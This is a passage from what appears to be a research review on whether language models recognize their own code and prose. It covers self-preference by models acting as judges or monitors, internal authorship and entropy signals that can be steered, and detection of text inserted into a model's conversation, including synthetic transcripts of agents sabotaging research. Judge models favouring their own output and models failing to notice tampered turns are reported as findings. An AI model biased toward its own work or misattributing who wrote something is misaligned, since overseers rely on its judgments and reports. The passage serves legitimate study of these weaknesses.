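GPT-5 lost its whole advantage over Grok, even though picking the longer program would still have been right 85.2% of the time. This suggests that it had relied on the documentation that made its programs long, not on length itself. DeepSeek had been claiming GPT-5's well documented programs as its own. Without the documentation, its score rose from 30.5% to 56.5%, which is close to guessing, so the rise doesn't mean that it became better at recognizing its code.

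Barkhordar and Thapa also repeated eight of the naming tests on normalized code, bringing the total number of results on such code to twelve. Ten of the twelve were between 43.6% and 57.8%, and none of those ten differed significantly from chance after correction for the number of tests. GPT-5.3-Codex's success rate at telling Gemini 2.5 Flash from GPT-5, which was one of the ten, fell from 76.2% to 57.8%.

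The two exceptions are consistent with the remaining differences in length. Claude Haiku picked the longer program in 64.5% of its pairs with GPT-5, but its own was longer in only 16%. From these figures, the formula above predicts a score of 40%, not far from the actual 35.3%. GPT-5.3-Codex improved from 7.8% to 39.2% at identifying Claude Opus's programs, but it still attributed the longer program to Claude Opus in 60.5% of pairs, although Claude Opus had written the longer one in only 27%.

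The ten results near chance rule out strong recognition but not weak recognition. Each rests on about 170 to 220 pairs, and the 95% intervals extend as far as 14 points from chance. Normalization also removed comments, names and layout together, so the experiment can't show how much each one mattered. Code full of names like `v3` may also look unlike anything a model would write, which could make the model's own programs seem unfamiliar even if they contain other signs of its style. Removing one kind of cue at a time would help with both problems.

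Normalization had a similar effect on preference. Claude Haiku judged its own program better than DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, while Gemini and DeepSeek preferred Claude Haiku's program on about 64% of the same pairs. This was the only clear case of self-preference in the fourth task. The gap was about as large when both programs passed the tests or both failed, so Claude Haiku wasn't simply better at spotting correct code. Much of the gap came from Claude Haiku preferring documented code, despite being told to ignore documentation. It also picked the documented program 76% of the time when comparing Gemini's code with DeepSeek's. On normalized code, Claude Haiku chose its own program over DeepSeek's 47.8% of the time, and Gemini chose Claude Haiku's program about as often (48.9%).

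### Changing the structure and keeping the comments

In their restyling experiment on MBPP+, a related set of exercises, Mahbub and Feng changed the structure of each program but left the comments alone, which is nearly the opposite of normalization. If models rely mostly on comments and docstrings, restyling should affect recognition much less than normalization does.

The results fit that prediction but are weak evidence for it. With the six rivals weighted equally, Llama 3.1 70B identified its own program 42.7% of the time before restyling and 40.3% afterwards, and Llama 3.3 70B went from 17.0% to 13.5%. But some of the samples were tiny. The judge's own program was also always the incorrect one, so a judge that picked the better program as its own would have scored low both before and after restyling.

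### How far the results reach

The programs in Barkhordar and Thapa's study were short. The five models' MBPP solutions averaged 7 to 20 lines. A monitor would usually review much more code at once. A longer program gives its author more choices, so it may carry more signs of who wrote it.

Most of the models that judged authorship were also small, fast or old. Larger models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on code in St. Amand and colleagues' pairwise test, but that test didn't rule out the quality heuristic, and nobody has repeated it with normalized code. Barkhordar and Thapa also didn't test the newest models that did so well at naming the company behind a piece of prose. Those models listed their observations before answering, whereas Barkhordar and Thapa asked for a single word or letter.

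A smaller problem is that most of the original tests took place in March 2026 and the tests on normalized code in September, so updates to the models could account for some of the changes. Claude Haiku scored the same when Barkhordar and Thapa repeated one test with the same prompt, which suggests that this effect was small, but they repeated only that one test in this way.

### What trained classifiers can still find

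Barkhordar and Thapa's very simple classifier weighs how often short strings of two to five characters occur in a program. They trained it on four fifths of the exercises and tested it on the rest, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing solutions. On original code, it correctly identified which of the five main models wrote the program 73.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Normalization reduced this to 40.7%.

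When the classifier had to choose which of two models wrote a normalized program, it was right 93 to 96% of the time if one of them was GPT-5 and 58 to 83% of the time otherwise. Length can't explain all of this, because the best length rule for telling GPT-5 from Gemini was right 67.9% of the time, compared with 96.0% for the classifier. GPT-5 must therefore solve exercises differently from the other models in ways that survive normalization. The classifier had an advantage over the models because it had seen about 200 labeled programs by each author, while the models had seen no examples. Training can also make a language model much better at recognizing its own code.

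Larger studies suggest that a program's structure reveals a good deal about which model wrote it. Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025), in *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, collected 32,000 C programs from eight models. Their best classifier was 97.6% accurate at telling GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o and 95.4% accurate at picking the right model out of five. When they removed the comments and retrained BERT, a small language model often used for classification, its accuracy fell from 94.8% to 91.6% with two models and from 92.7% to 85.5% with five. Comments were a useful cue but far from the only one. This is a milder test than normalization because it left variable names and layout in place.

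In *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) had twenty models each write ten solutions to each of 250 programming tasks, for a total of 50,000 programs. They made two altered versions of each program. They minified the first, which removed comments, spacing and line breaks. For the second, they used a tool called Terser, which also shortened the names. The researchers' own classifier did nearly as well on one version as on the other, so the table gives its results, in percent, only for the version with shortened names.

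| Task | Original code | Names shortened | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five GPT models | 95.8 | 90.0 | 20 |
| Ten models | 93.6 | 89.7 | 10 |
| Twenty models | 86.0 | 83.6 | 5 |

To see what the classifier might be using, Tihanyi and colleagues compared how programs by three of the models passed values from one variable to another, which doesn't depend on the variables' names. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical similarity was 0.40 between two programs by the same model and 0.19 between programs by different models.

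In both studies, the classifiers may have benefited from seeing the same tasks in training and testing. The C tasks came from 300 templates, and each model answered each template about 13 times with different details. In the JavaScript study, each model solved every task ten times. A classifier could learn how GPT-4o usually solves a particular task and recognize its other solutions to that task. When Tihanyi and colleagues tested 500 programs for new tasks, the accuracy of one of their classifiers fell by only one or two points. They used only unaltered code, so the test doesn't show how well the classifiers would handle new tasks once names and layout are removed.

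*Code Fingerprints* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) kept training and test tasks separate from the start. On new Python problems, its classifier identified which of four models had written the solution 98.2% of the time when the code had comments and 85.3% when it had none, compared with 25% for guessing. The classifier was usually less accurate on easy problems, and Guo and colleagues suggest this is because an easy problem often has one standard solution, which every model writes in nearly the same way. If so, Barkhordar and Thapa's short exercises may understate how much of a model's style would survive normalization in longer programs.

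Accuracy is much lower when there are many possible authors and the test programs come from less familiar sources. *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Ispas and Nisioi, 2026) describes an entry in a competition to attribute code to one of 11 sources. The entry scored 0.42 out of 1 on a measure that weights every source equally, and placed seventh among 34 teams. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on code by people and by 77 models from 11 families. The best classifier scored 0.33 on a similar measure. The average score across all classifiers was 0.15 for models that had appeared in the training data and 0.05 for new models from the same families. Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to name the family with no training on the task, scored about 0.05, no better than guessing.

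## Chat roles and the signals inside the model

Classifiers trained on labeled examples can find signs of authorship that survive paraphrase and normalization, while the models that wrote the text mostly can't. A model might still detect these signs internally without its answer reflecting them. Researchers can check this in open-weight models by recording and changing their internal activity. They have found several signals related to authorship, but one of the clearest comes from the role label above a message, regardless of who wrote the words.

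### The same words under three labels

For each token, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called a hidden state, which the next layer builds on. Li and colleagues compared the hidden states that 25 open-weight models produced for the same message in different chat roles. They used 150 short descriptions, such as an account of a ledger page with three entries. None contained "I", "you" or instructions. Each appeared once as an assistant message, once as a user message and once as a system message, and only the role label and any formatting attached to it differed.

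For each layer, they measured how far apart the three versions were and calculated

$$R_A = \frac{D_{US}}{\tfrac{1}{2}(D_{AU} + D_{AS})},$$

where $D_{US}$ is the distance between the user and system versions, and $D_{AU}$ and $D_{AS}$ are the distances from the assistant version to each of them. If the user and system versions are 1 unit apart and the assistant version is 4 units from both, $R_A$ is 0.25. A low value means that the assistant version stands apart from the other two.

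A layer counted as marking the model's own role if the assistant version stood out most in at least 80% of 75 test descriptions. A model counted as marking its role if at least one layer after the first third of its layers did so. Thirteen of the 25 models met this criterion. In Qwen3.8-27B, all 64 layers marked the role, and $R_A$ was already 0.26 after the first layer. The model's initial representations of the words "assistant", "user" and "system" are almost equally far apart, so the difference arises as the model processes the conversation.

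Li and colleagues then asked each model whether "you", the user or the system had written the message. Qwen3.8-27B gave "you" a probability of 0.77 when the message had the assistant label and at most 0.07 when it had the user or system label. Seven models met the study's standard for recognizing their own messages, a gap of at least 0.10. The table shows how often these seven answered "you". It also includes GLM-4.6V-Flash, which has the mark in every layer but doesn't use it when answering directly.

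| Model | How it answered | Assistant label | Other label (higher of the two) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | directly | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | after reasoning | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | after reasoning | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| gpt-oss-20b | after reasoning | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | after reasoning | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | after reasoning | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | default setting | 0.35 | 0.12 |
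| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | after reasoning | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | directly | 0.55 | 0.54 |

All seven models that recognized their own messages were among the thirteen, out of 25, that carried the mark. If the two properties were unrelated, the chance of this would be $\binom{13}{7}/\binom{25}{7}$, or about 0.004. The result depends somewhat on the cutoffs. Moonlight-16B-A3B doesn't carry the mark by the 80% rule, but it gave "you" a higher probability under the assistant label for 136 of the 150 descriptions. Its average gap was about 0.07, just too small to count.

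Li and colleagues gave every model the same descriptions, in Chinese or English, so "recognized" means only that a model used the assistant label, not that it identified its own writing. Relying on the label makes sense in ordinary use, when only the model's replies appear under it. But the label can't distinguish the candidate texts when they all have it, as in the behavioral tests that put them in the assistant's turns.

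Part of the signal may come from formatting other than the role word. Qwen's chat format puts an empty reasoning block before each earlier assistant message. When Li and colleagues left out this block, the probability of "you" in direct answers fell from 0.79 to 0.10. When the model reasoned before answering, it still claimed 63% of the messages as its own. Gemma 4 31B has no such extra formatting, but it recognized its own messages when they came after a user's request, though not when they opened the conversation.

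### Removing and creating the claim

To test whether models use the mark, Li and colleagues edited it. They identified the eight directions in each layer along which the assistant and user versions of a message differed most. A direction is a fixed pattern of change in the hidden state, so the state can be changed along it without altering the rest. They then replaced an assistant message's values along these directions with those the same text would have had as a user message, without changing the text or its label.

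This edit removed the claim of authorship in all six edited models, and the rate of "you" fell to 0.07 or less. The reverse edit made the models claim user messages more often, closing 65% of the gap between the two labels for Qwen3.8-27B's direct answers but only 9% for GLM-5.3-Flash. Editing eight random directions changed the rate by at most 0.15. The models could still report the last number in the message and multiply two unrelated numbers at least 93% of the time, so the edits hadn't simply damaged their ability to read or calculate.

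The same edits also affected a game in which the models weren't asked who had written anything. One player sets a secret number and the other guesses it. A message announces that its writer is the setter, so a model should reply "Go ahead" if the message appears under the assistant label and guess if it appears under the user label. With one of two sets of instructions, gpt-oss-120b acted as the setter in every game with its own announcement before the edit, and in none after it. Qwen3.8-27B, answering directly, still acted as the setter even though the same kind of edit had stopped it from claiming authorship, so it must have been able to work out its role from something else.

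Training seems to matter more than architecture, since Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B have the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B but don't carry the mark. Li and colleagues suspect that the mark comes from training models as agents, which have to keep their own records apart from material written by others. They haven't tested this by comparing a model before and after such training.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that a model's internal signal for a message's role depends more on how the text sounds than on its label, and that rewording the text can weaken that signal. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' results, because their neutral descriptions didn't sound like any particular role, which left the label as the only cue. If the text had a distinctive voice, the wording could override the label.

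### Lower entropy on a model's own text

The entropy of a model's predictions as it reads is a different signal, and it does depend on who chose the words. Entropy is 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) when two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, but only 0.06 nats when one has 0.99 and the other 0.01.

G. and Lindsey found a median entropy of 0.02 nats when Llama 3.1 70B processed its own chat replies and 1.74 nats when it read ordinary web text. Those texts also differ in subject and format, so for a fairer comparison the researchers had five models answer the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work and what causes earthquakes. The models were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, Gemma 2 27B, DeepSeek 67B and Yi 1.5 34B. Each model then read all five sets of answers as if they were its own replies.

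Every model had lower average entropy on its own answers than on those of any other model. This rules out the explanation that one model's answers were the easiest for every model to predict. For Llama, the difference appeared whether the answers were in an assistant message, in a user message or without chat formatting, and it was largest in an assistant message. The role label and the answer's author therefore each affected entropy. The base version of Llama showed almost no difference in entropy between the chat version's answers and those of other models.

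The effect grew with model size. Models of about 2 billion parameters had roughly the same entropy on their own text as on other models' text, while models of about 70 billion had a gap of 0.1 to 0.4 nats. Only two or three models represented each size.

G. and Lindsey also followed one model, OLMo 3 32B, through its training. The base model showed no effect. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, entropy was lower on the model's own text than on other models' text in assistant messages, but higher in the other two formats. The effect appeared in all three formats after the next stage, DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers widened the gap further. The early appearance is surprising because neither fine-tuning nor DPO needs to use text that the model has just written,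 so a model may not have to practice on its own output to respond differently to it.

The effect also appears outside a model's usual style. When G. and Lindsey told all five models to play pirates, each had its lowest entropy on its own pirate text, and the result was the same with scientists. But Llama's entropy went up when it wrote as one character and read as another, and it was lowest when Llama both wrote and read as the ordinary assistant.

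G. linked these differences to authorship claims in the experiment with 22 characters. For each character, G. measured Llama's entropy when it read the character's summaries as the ordinary assistant and when it read them in character. The larger the difference between the two, the less likely the assistant was to say that it had written the summaries (a correlation of −0.81). This explains the librarian and pirate results fairly well, since the assistant can predict a librarian's sentences more easily than a pirate's.

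### How surprise changes entropy

A likely cause of the lower entropy is that a model's own text surprises it less. The surprise of a token is $S = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. When a model samples tokens from its own predictions, the average surprise equals the entropy:

$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \sum_v p_v(-\log p_v) = H.$$

If another author chooses the tokens with probabilities $q_v$, the average surprise is $-\sum_v q_v \log p_v$ instead. This is usually higher, because the other author sometimes picks tokens to which the reading model assigns low probability.

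G. and Lindsey tested whether surprise affects the next prediction. They took a fixed piece of context, added one token at a time from different places in the model's list of likely continuations, and measured how the entropy changed. The changes roughly followed a straight line:

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta.$$

Here $S-H$ is how much more surprising the token was than expected, $a$ is the model's sensitivity to that excess, and $\beta$ is the change when a token is exactly as surprising as expected. The base and chat models had similar sensitivity. The main difference was in $\beta$, which was close to zero for web text but strongly negative when the chat model was starting a reply. In a chat, entropy therefore falls even when tokens are no more predictable than expected, and surprising tokens raise it again.

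They also changed the surprise signal inside the model. Moving Llama's hidden states towards the pattern for high surprise raised the entropy of its predictions, and moving them towards low surprise lowered it. This suggests that the surprise signal helps control how confident the model is. A separate internal pattern tracked entropy itself, but changing it hardly affected the predictions.

Llama also has very low entropy on famous passages that it memorized but didn't write, such as the Declaration of Independence. In G.'s test, it still gave almost no probability to having written them, so its answers must depend on more than how predictable the text is.

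### Familiarity and preference

A judge could still favor predictable text without identifying its author. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed this as the cause of self-preference. They measured bias using conversations and human votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena). A judge's bias was how often it picked its own answer when people preferred that answer, minus how often it picked the other answer when people preferred the other. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time in the first case and 42.5% in the second, a bias of 52 percentage points.

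The researchers couldn't get token probabilities from GPT-4, so they tested their explanation on six older open-weight models, including Vicuna 13B. Four of the six favored answers with lower perplexity (lower average surprise) more strongly than human voters did. When answers were equally predictable, these four treated their own and others' alike. All the judges had lower average perplexity on their own answers, so those answers could win without the judge recognizing them. However, OASST-Pythia 12B, one of the four, fits this account poorly because its measured self-preference was slightly negative, even though it favored predictable answers and found its own more predictable.

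Later results suggest that familiarity explains only part of self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs within the quarter that each judge found most predictable, where self-preference should have disappeared if familiarity were the whole cause. The self-preference ratio, where 1 means no self-preference, was 1.48 for coding tasks but only 1.03 for health questions. Self-preference was also stronger for outputs that the judges recognized as their own.

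Labels can shift scores even when the text stays the same. In one set of results from *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges gave their own work an average of 5.16 when it was labeled as theirs and 4.60 when it was labeled as someone else's. Other models' work got 5.09 and 4.52 under the same labels. The label changed the average by more than half a point, and the true author made a difference of less than 0.1. Perplexity can't explain the label's effect, because the words are equally familiar to the judge under either label. Panickssery and colleagues found a similar effect on one of their two news collections when they swapped author names. A judge may therefore favor a text because it is familiar, because the judge identifies it as its own, or both.

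### Saying that text was inserted

G. and Lindsey also found a separate mechanism when they tested whether a model can report where text came from. They asked Llama 3.1 70B open questions such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sometimes began its reply with inserted words such as "Haggis is". They told the model there was a 50% chance of an insertion. After answering, it had to say whether the start of its reply had been inserted.

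The topic of a reply from the chat version of Llama is usually set before the model writes its first word. If that topic were pizza, the model could detect that a reply about haggis didn't match. To test this, G. and Lindsey let the model write its whole answer, then replaced its stored record of the open question with that of a request to describe haggis. They left the answer unchanged. With the new record in place, an inserted "Haggis is" would look intended.

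The replacement changed the model's answer in both directions. When the text had been inserted, Llama gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 across five subjects. After the swap, the probability fell below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth. In the reverse test, the model had chosen its own topic and correctly reported no insertion. Replacing its record of the question with one about a different topic made it falsely report an insertion in all eight subjects, for at least some timings of the swap.

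G. and Lindsey then split the effect of the swap into the part that involved the internal patterns for surprise and entropy and the remainder. Adding only the surprise and entropy part did not change the verdict, while adding only the remainder reproduced the whole effect. Llama therefore made this report by comparing its answer with a stored plan rather than using the surprise signal that affects its entropy. Claude models seem to make a similar check in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, where changing a model's earlier internal activity can lead it to accept an inserted word as intended.

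G. and Lindsey suggest that the separate routes could reconcile Wataoka and colleagues' results with the finding that Llama 3 8B's authorship answers hardly follow perplexity. Predictability could influence a judge model's preferences without determining its answers about authorship. But their insertion test took place within one conversation, where the model still had a record of its plan. It has no such record when its text is pasted into a new conversation.

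Signals related to entropy may matter more in that case. G. asked Llama 3.1 70B whether it had written various one-sentence summaries. It gave "Me" an average probability of 0.85 for its own summaries and 0.16 for human ones. When G. pushed its hidden states along a direction linked to entropy, both figures moved to about 0.99 at one extreme and about 0.05 at the other. Most of this effect came from changing the tokens before the summary. When G. changed only the summary's own tokens, the model became less likely to claim its own summaries, whichever way G. pushed. The entropy direction can therefore control how readily the model claims text, but a large enough push makes it claim its own summaries and human ones about equally.

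### A direction for claiming authorship

Ackerman and Panickssery found a direction with a similar effect in the chat version of Llama 3 8B. They selected 290 pairs of texts, each with one text by the model and one by a person, for which the model had judged both authors correctly. They averaged the difference in hidden states between the two, then removed parts related to saying "yes", "A" or "me". The remaining direction was associated with claiming authorship.

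Adding enough of this direction around layer 16 of 32 made the model claim it wrote every text in the test, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them. When asked an open-ended question about who wrote a news article on election lawsuits, the unaltered model guessed a journalist. With the direction added, it answered, "I think that I wrote this!" Adding the direction at that layer had no effect on an unrelated yes/no task, so the direction wasn't just making the model more likely to agree.

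The model also seems to use this direction on its own. When Ackerman and Panickssery removed it, claims of authorship fell from about 50% to under 30%, regardless of who had written the text. When they applied it only to the words of a text, and not at the point where the model gives its answer, the model became more likely to claim that text, and in pairwise tests it could switch its choice to that text.

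The direction responds to features that many chat models share. It was most active on cheerful, conversational texts and pointed the other way on unpleasant or technical ones. Even in the base version, it was slightly more active on the model's own text than on human text. That activity correlated with the answer only in the chat version, and only weakly, at about 0.11 to 0.14 in size. Manipulating the direction is a powerful way to control what the model claims, but its natural activity is weak evidence of whether the model wrote a particular text.

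### Hidden states and wrong answers

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked in *Cognitive Surgery* whether hidden states could identify a model's own text when its answers could not. They gave individual tests to three models with about 8 billion parameters, using responses to general, financial, medical, legal and psychological questions. The comparison texts came from people, ChatGPT and the other models in the experiment.

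They collected the hidden state from the last layer at the last token of each text. From labeled examples, they found 64 directions that best described the model's own texts and 64 that best described another author's. For a new text, they checked which set captured more of its hidden state and pushed the model towards the matching answer. The table shows the model's average accuracy before and after this procedure, followed by two of the post-procedure results, all in percent.

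| Model | Usual answers | With hidden-state method | Against human text | Against the hardest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 39.4 | 83.3 | 99.5 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7 | 66.2 | 67.3 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen3 8B | 48.8 | 88.0 | 98.3 | 72.5 |

The hidden states clearly contained information that the usual answers didn't reflect. Human text was again much easier to separate from a model's own text than the most similar model's text was. A classifier built from labeled texts made the decision and the models only repeated it, although Zhou and colleagues describe the result as awakening an ability the models already had. Ackerman and Panickssery's direction, by contrast, changes the answer without a prior step that identifies who wrote the text.

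It is also unclear how much of the information in Qwen's hidden states is about Qwen itself. Before anyone asked about authorship, these states separated human text from ChatGPT's as well as from Qwen's own. Any model that reads a text has to represent its vocabulary, length and tone, and a classifier can use those to identify an author. It would be useful to have Llama read Qwen's and ChatGPT's answers for comparison. If Llama's hidden states separated them just as well, the separation in Qwen's would show only that Qwen and ChatGPT write differently.

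Zhou and colleagues blame the wrong answers on information lost when the model turns its hidden state into word probabilities. Some loss is unavoidable, since a yes/no answer contains much less information than the thousands of numbers in a hidden state. But that doesn't explain why the model loses the authorship information when that is what it was asked for. The model may never have learned which differences in its hidden states correspond to "I wrote this".

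### What rewording should do to the signals

No published test seems to have measured these signals before and after another model reworded the text, apart from Ye and colleagues' work on roles and the artificial mark that survived DIPPER's paraphrase. The predictions below are therefore inferences from how the signals work.

Li and colleagues' role mark should mostly survive rewording as long as the message keeps its role label. The mark appeared in test descriptions worded differently from those used to find its directions. Ye and colleagues' results suggest an exception for text that sounds strongly like a particular role. Moving a message from the assistant role to the user role should remove the mark even if the wording stays the same.

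The entropy signal should weaken when another model rewords the text, because the new author's choices will usually surprise the original model more. A few synonyms should matter less. Suppose that a model's entropy is 0.5 nats and that, in G. and Lindsey's formula, $a$ is 0.3 and $\beta$ is −0.1 (all invented values). A synonym with a surprise of 4 nats raises the entropy to

$$0.5\,\left(1 + 0.3 \times \frac{4 - 0.5}{0.5} - 0.1\right) = 1.5.$$

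If each of the next four tokens has a surprise of 0.5, the entropy falls to 1.05, then 0.78, 0.62 and 0.52, so the disturbance is large but brief. A full paraphrase would keep adding surprising words before the entropy could settle. G. and Lindsey fitted the formula to single added tokens, and this example applies it beyond that case, but it shows why two swaps and a full paraphrase could have very different effects.

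In Mahbub and Feng's experiment, judges favored their own wrong answers more often after rewording the rival's answers. Wataoka and colleagues' account implies the opposite, because a rival's answer should become more predictable to the judge once the judge has reworded it, and the judge should then rate it higher. The result counts against familiarity as the main cause of self-preference in that test, although nobody measured how predictable the reworded answers were. An argument in the judge's own words might still be unpredictable to the judge if it disagrees with the conclusion.

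Paraphrase may barely affect the authorship direction if the new text keeps a friendly, conversational tone, but rewriting the same content as dry technical prose should make the direction less active. The comparison with a stored plan should also still work after a paraphrase that keeps the topic, at least within the same conversation, because the mismatch in G. and Lindsey's test was between haggis and some other food.

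The outcome is harder to predict for Zhou and colleagues' hidden-state method. Outside classifiers trained on examples paraphrased the same way can still identify most paraphrased responses, so a model's hidden states probably still contain some of that information. But the directions that separated the original texts might not separate the paraphrased ones. Researchers could test this by applying the original directions to paraphrased text and then fitting new ones. If only the new directions worked, the hidden states would still contain the information, but in a form the original directions don't detect.

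## Agent transcripts and inserted turns

The software that runs a model as an agent keeps a transcript of what the model writes and does. Models recognize their own transcripts unreliably. Claude Opus 4.5 distinguished its own software runs from other models' with a balanced accuracy of 80% or 52%, depending on how researchers asked the question. On chat transcripts, some of its apparent skill came from a hidden tag that the testing software had added by accident. Outside classifiers do better, identifying the agent or model behind a transcript about 86 to 99% of the time. They rely largely on the agent's actions, which can stay the same when the text is reworded.

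### What a transcript adds to a text

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug. It searches the project, opens two files, edits one, runs the tests, reads an error message, edits the file again and submits the result. The transcript lists these actions in order, with short messages from the model in between, along with tool output such as file contents and the error message. This output can make up most of the transcript. It contains little of the model's own style because other people and programs wrote it, although it depends on what the model chose to open or run.

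A transcript usually also shows whether the agent succeeded, and the software that stores it may add labels or identifiers that a human reader never sees. A model asked who wrote the transcript can use any of this information, even if the information is unrelated to the author.

### Text inserted into short conversations

Wang and colleagues began with simple conversations in which they could control who wrote what. GPT-5 wrote 1,527 questions about everyday choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games, and reworded each one seven ways. The researchers kept a question for a model only if the model gave the same answer all seven times, so they knew its usual answer to each question they kept. This left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5.

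They then put text into the model's side of the conversation that argued for or against that answer. The text was an unfinished piece of reasoning, the first 15 to 30 words of a reply, or a complete earlier reply, after which the user asked for a final decision. They recorded whether the model said afterwards that some of its text wasn't its own, which they call detection. They also recorded whether it ended up rejecting the position in the inserted text, which they call resistance and which a model can show without noticing the insertion.

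When the inserted text opposed its usual answer, Opus 4.5 detected 34% of inserted reasoning, 35% of inserted openings and 9% of inserted earlier replies. It raised no false alarms on untampered conversations, so its balanced accuracy is ½(1 + detection rate), which matches the 55 to 68% that Wang and colleagues report.

The model had to answer immediately in these tests. Detection rose when it could reason first, or when the question explained how insertion works and what to look for. With the strongest prompting, Opus detected 95% of the inserted reasoning. Accuracy was lower in every condition when the question didn't mention insertion than with the standard question.

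The 95% is hard to interpret because outsiders can't write into Opus's hidden reasoning. The researchers instead put the text in the visible reply, after a tag that marks it as reasoning. In 97% of the cases where Opus detected such text, it cited an unusual structure, chiefly this tag. But both of the untampered replies that the researchers print for this condition start with the same tag, and Opus rarely flagged untampered replies, so the tag may be only part of the explanation.

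Even more important, the model being tested had written the inserted text itself, following an instruction to argue for a given position. Most self-recognition studies would count such text as the model's own. Here the correct answer was "not me", because Wang and colleagues were measuring whether a model can tell that a passage didn't arise in the current conversation.

Opus seems to have detected the insertions by noticing that text it had written for that purpose didn't sound like its usual replies. When the researchers gave it five of its ordinary replies to imitate while writing the insertions, its detection rates fell from 34, 35 and 9% to 6, 0 and 0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate on inserted reasoning fell from 89% to 4%. These models evidently respond to how they normally write, which is a form of self-recognition, but it mostly fails when the same model carefully imitates its usual style.

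### Style affects detection, preference affects resistance

Wang and colleagues also had four other models reword the inserted text while keeping its position and arguments. The table gives odds ratios for how detection and resistance changed when the text was reworded and when it opposed the model's usual answer. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, and one of 4.7 would raise a detection rate from 20% to 54%.

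| Model | Detection, reworded text | Detection, opposing text | Resistance, reworded text | Resistance, opposing text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 16.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 13.5 |

An unfamiliar style mainly made the Claude models more likely to say that the text wasn't theirs. An unfamiliar opinion mainly made them return to their usual answer. The 1.6 for Opus nearly disappears in an analysis that allows for differences between questions. Rewording didn't affect detection by Gemini 3 Flash, but it made the model somewhat less likely to resist.

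A model that recognized nothing would show a similarly large effect of opinion on resistance. If it gave its usual answer regardless of the inserted text, it would count as resisting whenever the text disagreed with that answer and never when the text agreed. Resistance is therefore poor evidence of recognition. A further test with moral questions and statements about seeking power supports this. Opus resisted 87% of the inserted reasoning, compared with 49% for everyday choices, but its balanced accuracy at detecting inserted text fell from 67% to 53%. When it objected openly, it blamed the question or called the inserted reply its own mistake.

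In the rewording experiment, Claude models claimed their own text less often after another model had reworded it, which suggests that paraphrase can keep them from recognizing their own writing. This is close to the missing test for prose, in which a third model rewrites a model's text and the model then says whether it wrote it. The comparison is imperfect because the original text was already unlike the Claude models' normal writing, and because they were asked about tampering in the present conversation.

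Models that rarely detected ordinary insertions sometimes detected those in extreme styles. Gemma 3 27B flagged 1% of insertions written in capital letters, 33% of those in pirate dialect and 96% of those in a cute style of internet speech. Qwen3 Coder and DeepSeek V3 flagged fewer than 8% in any of these styles. Low detection can mean that the style difference was too small for that model to react to.

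### Replaced turns in other conversations

To compare models on the same material, Wang and colleagues took 198 conversations from two public collections and replaced one assistant message in each with text from another source. They asked 14 models to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was that someone had inserted or edited that message. None of the models had taken part in the original conversations, so this tests whether they notice a break in someone else's style.

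The score is the probability that a replaced message gets a higher suspicion rating than an original one, with 0.5 as chance. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.80. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini scored between 0.34 and 0.43, so they tended to rate the replacements as less suspicious than the originals. Which model had written the replacement made little difference.

In one version, GPT-4o mini paraphrased its own replacement text before the researchers inserted it. In a second version, one model imitated another's style. Neither change made the insertions harder to notice, and several models rated them as slightly more suspicious. The new style may fit the surrounding conversation no better than the old one.

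Models that could spot a replacement when asked almost never mentioned one unprompted. When told only to continue the conversation, all 14 models commented on possible tampering in fewer than 1% of their replies.

An inserted turn can also change the style of what the model writes next. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) had one model take over a conversation that another had begun. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took over from Claude Sonnet 5.5 after four turns, a classifier's success at recognizing that Claude hadn't written DeepSeek's replies fell from 97% to 72%, because the replies had become more like Claude's. The effect was still present six turns later. Having a third model restate the earlier turns removed much of it, which indicates that DeepSeek had picked up the conversation's style as well as its subject. A model reviewing a conversation with inserted turns may therefore find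 that its own replies resemble them.

### Software tasks and chat logs

For a more realistic test, Wang and colleagues used 500 synthetic transcripts in which an agent does something seriously harmful, such as sabotaging research. In 88% of cases, Opus 4.5 correctly said that it hadn't produced the earlier messages. But the researchers had no comparable transcripts by Opus itself, so they couldn't measure how often it would have disowned its own misconduct.

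They avoided this problem by using 17,835 harmless transcripts from six models. Some were attempts to fix bugs in real software projects, taken from the SWE-bench benchmark. Others were agent tasks or ordinary chats in which another model played the user. The researchers reloaded the saved transcripts and asked each model whether it had written the assistant's messages. When testing a Claude model, they left out transcripts by other Claude models.

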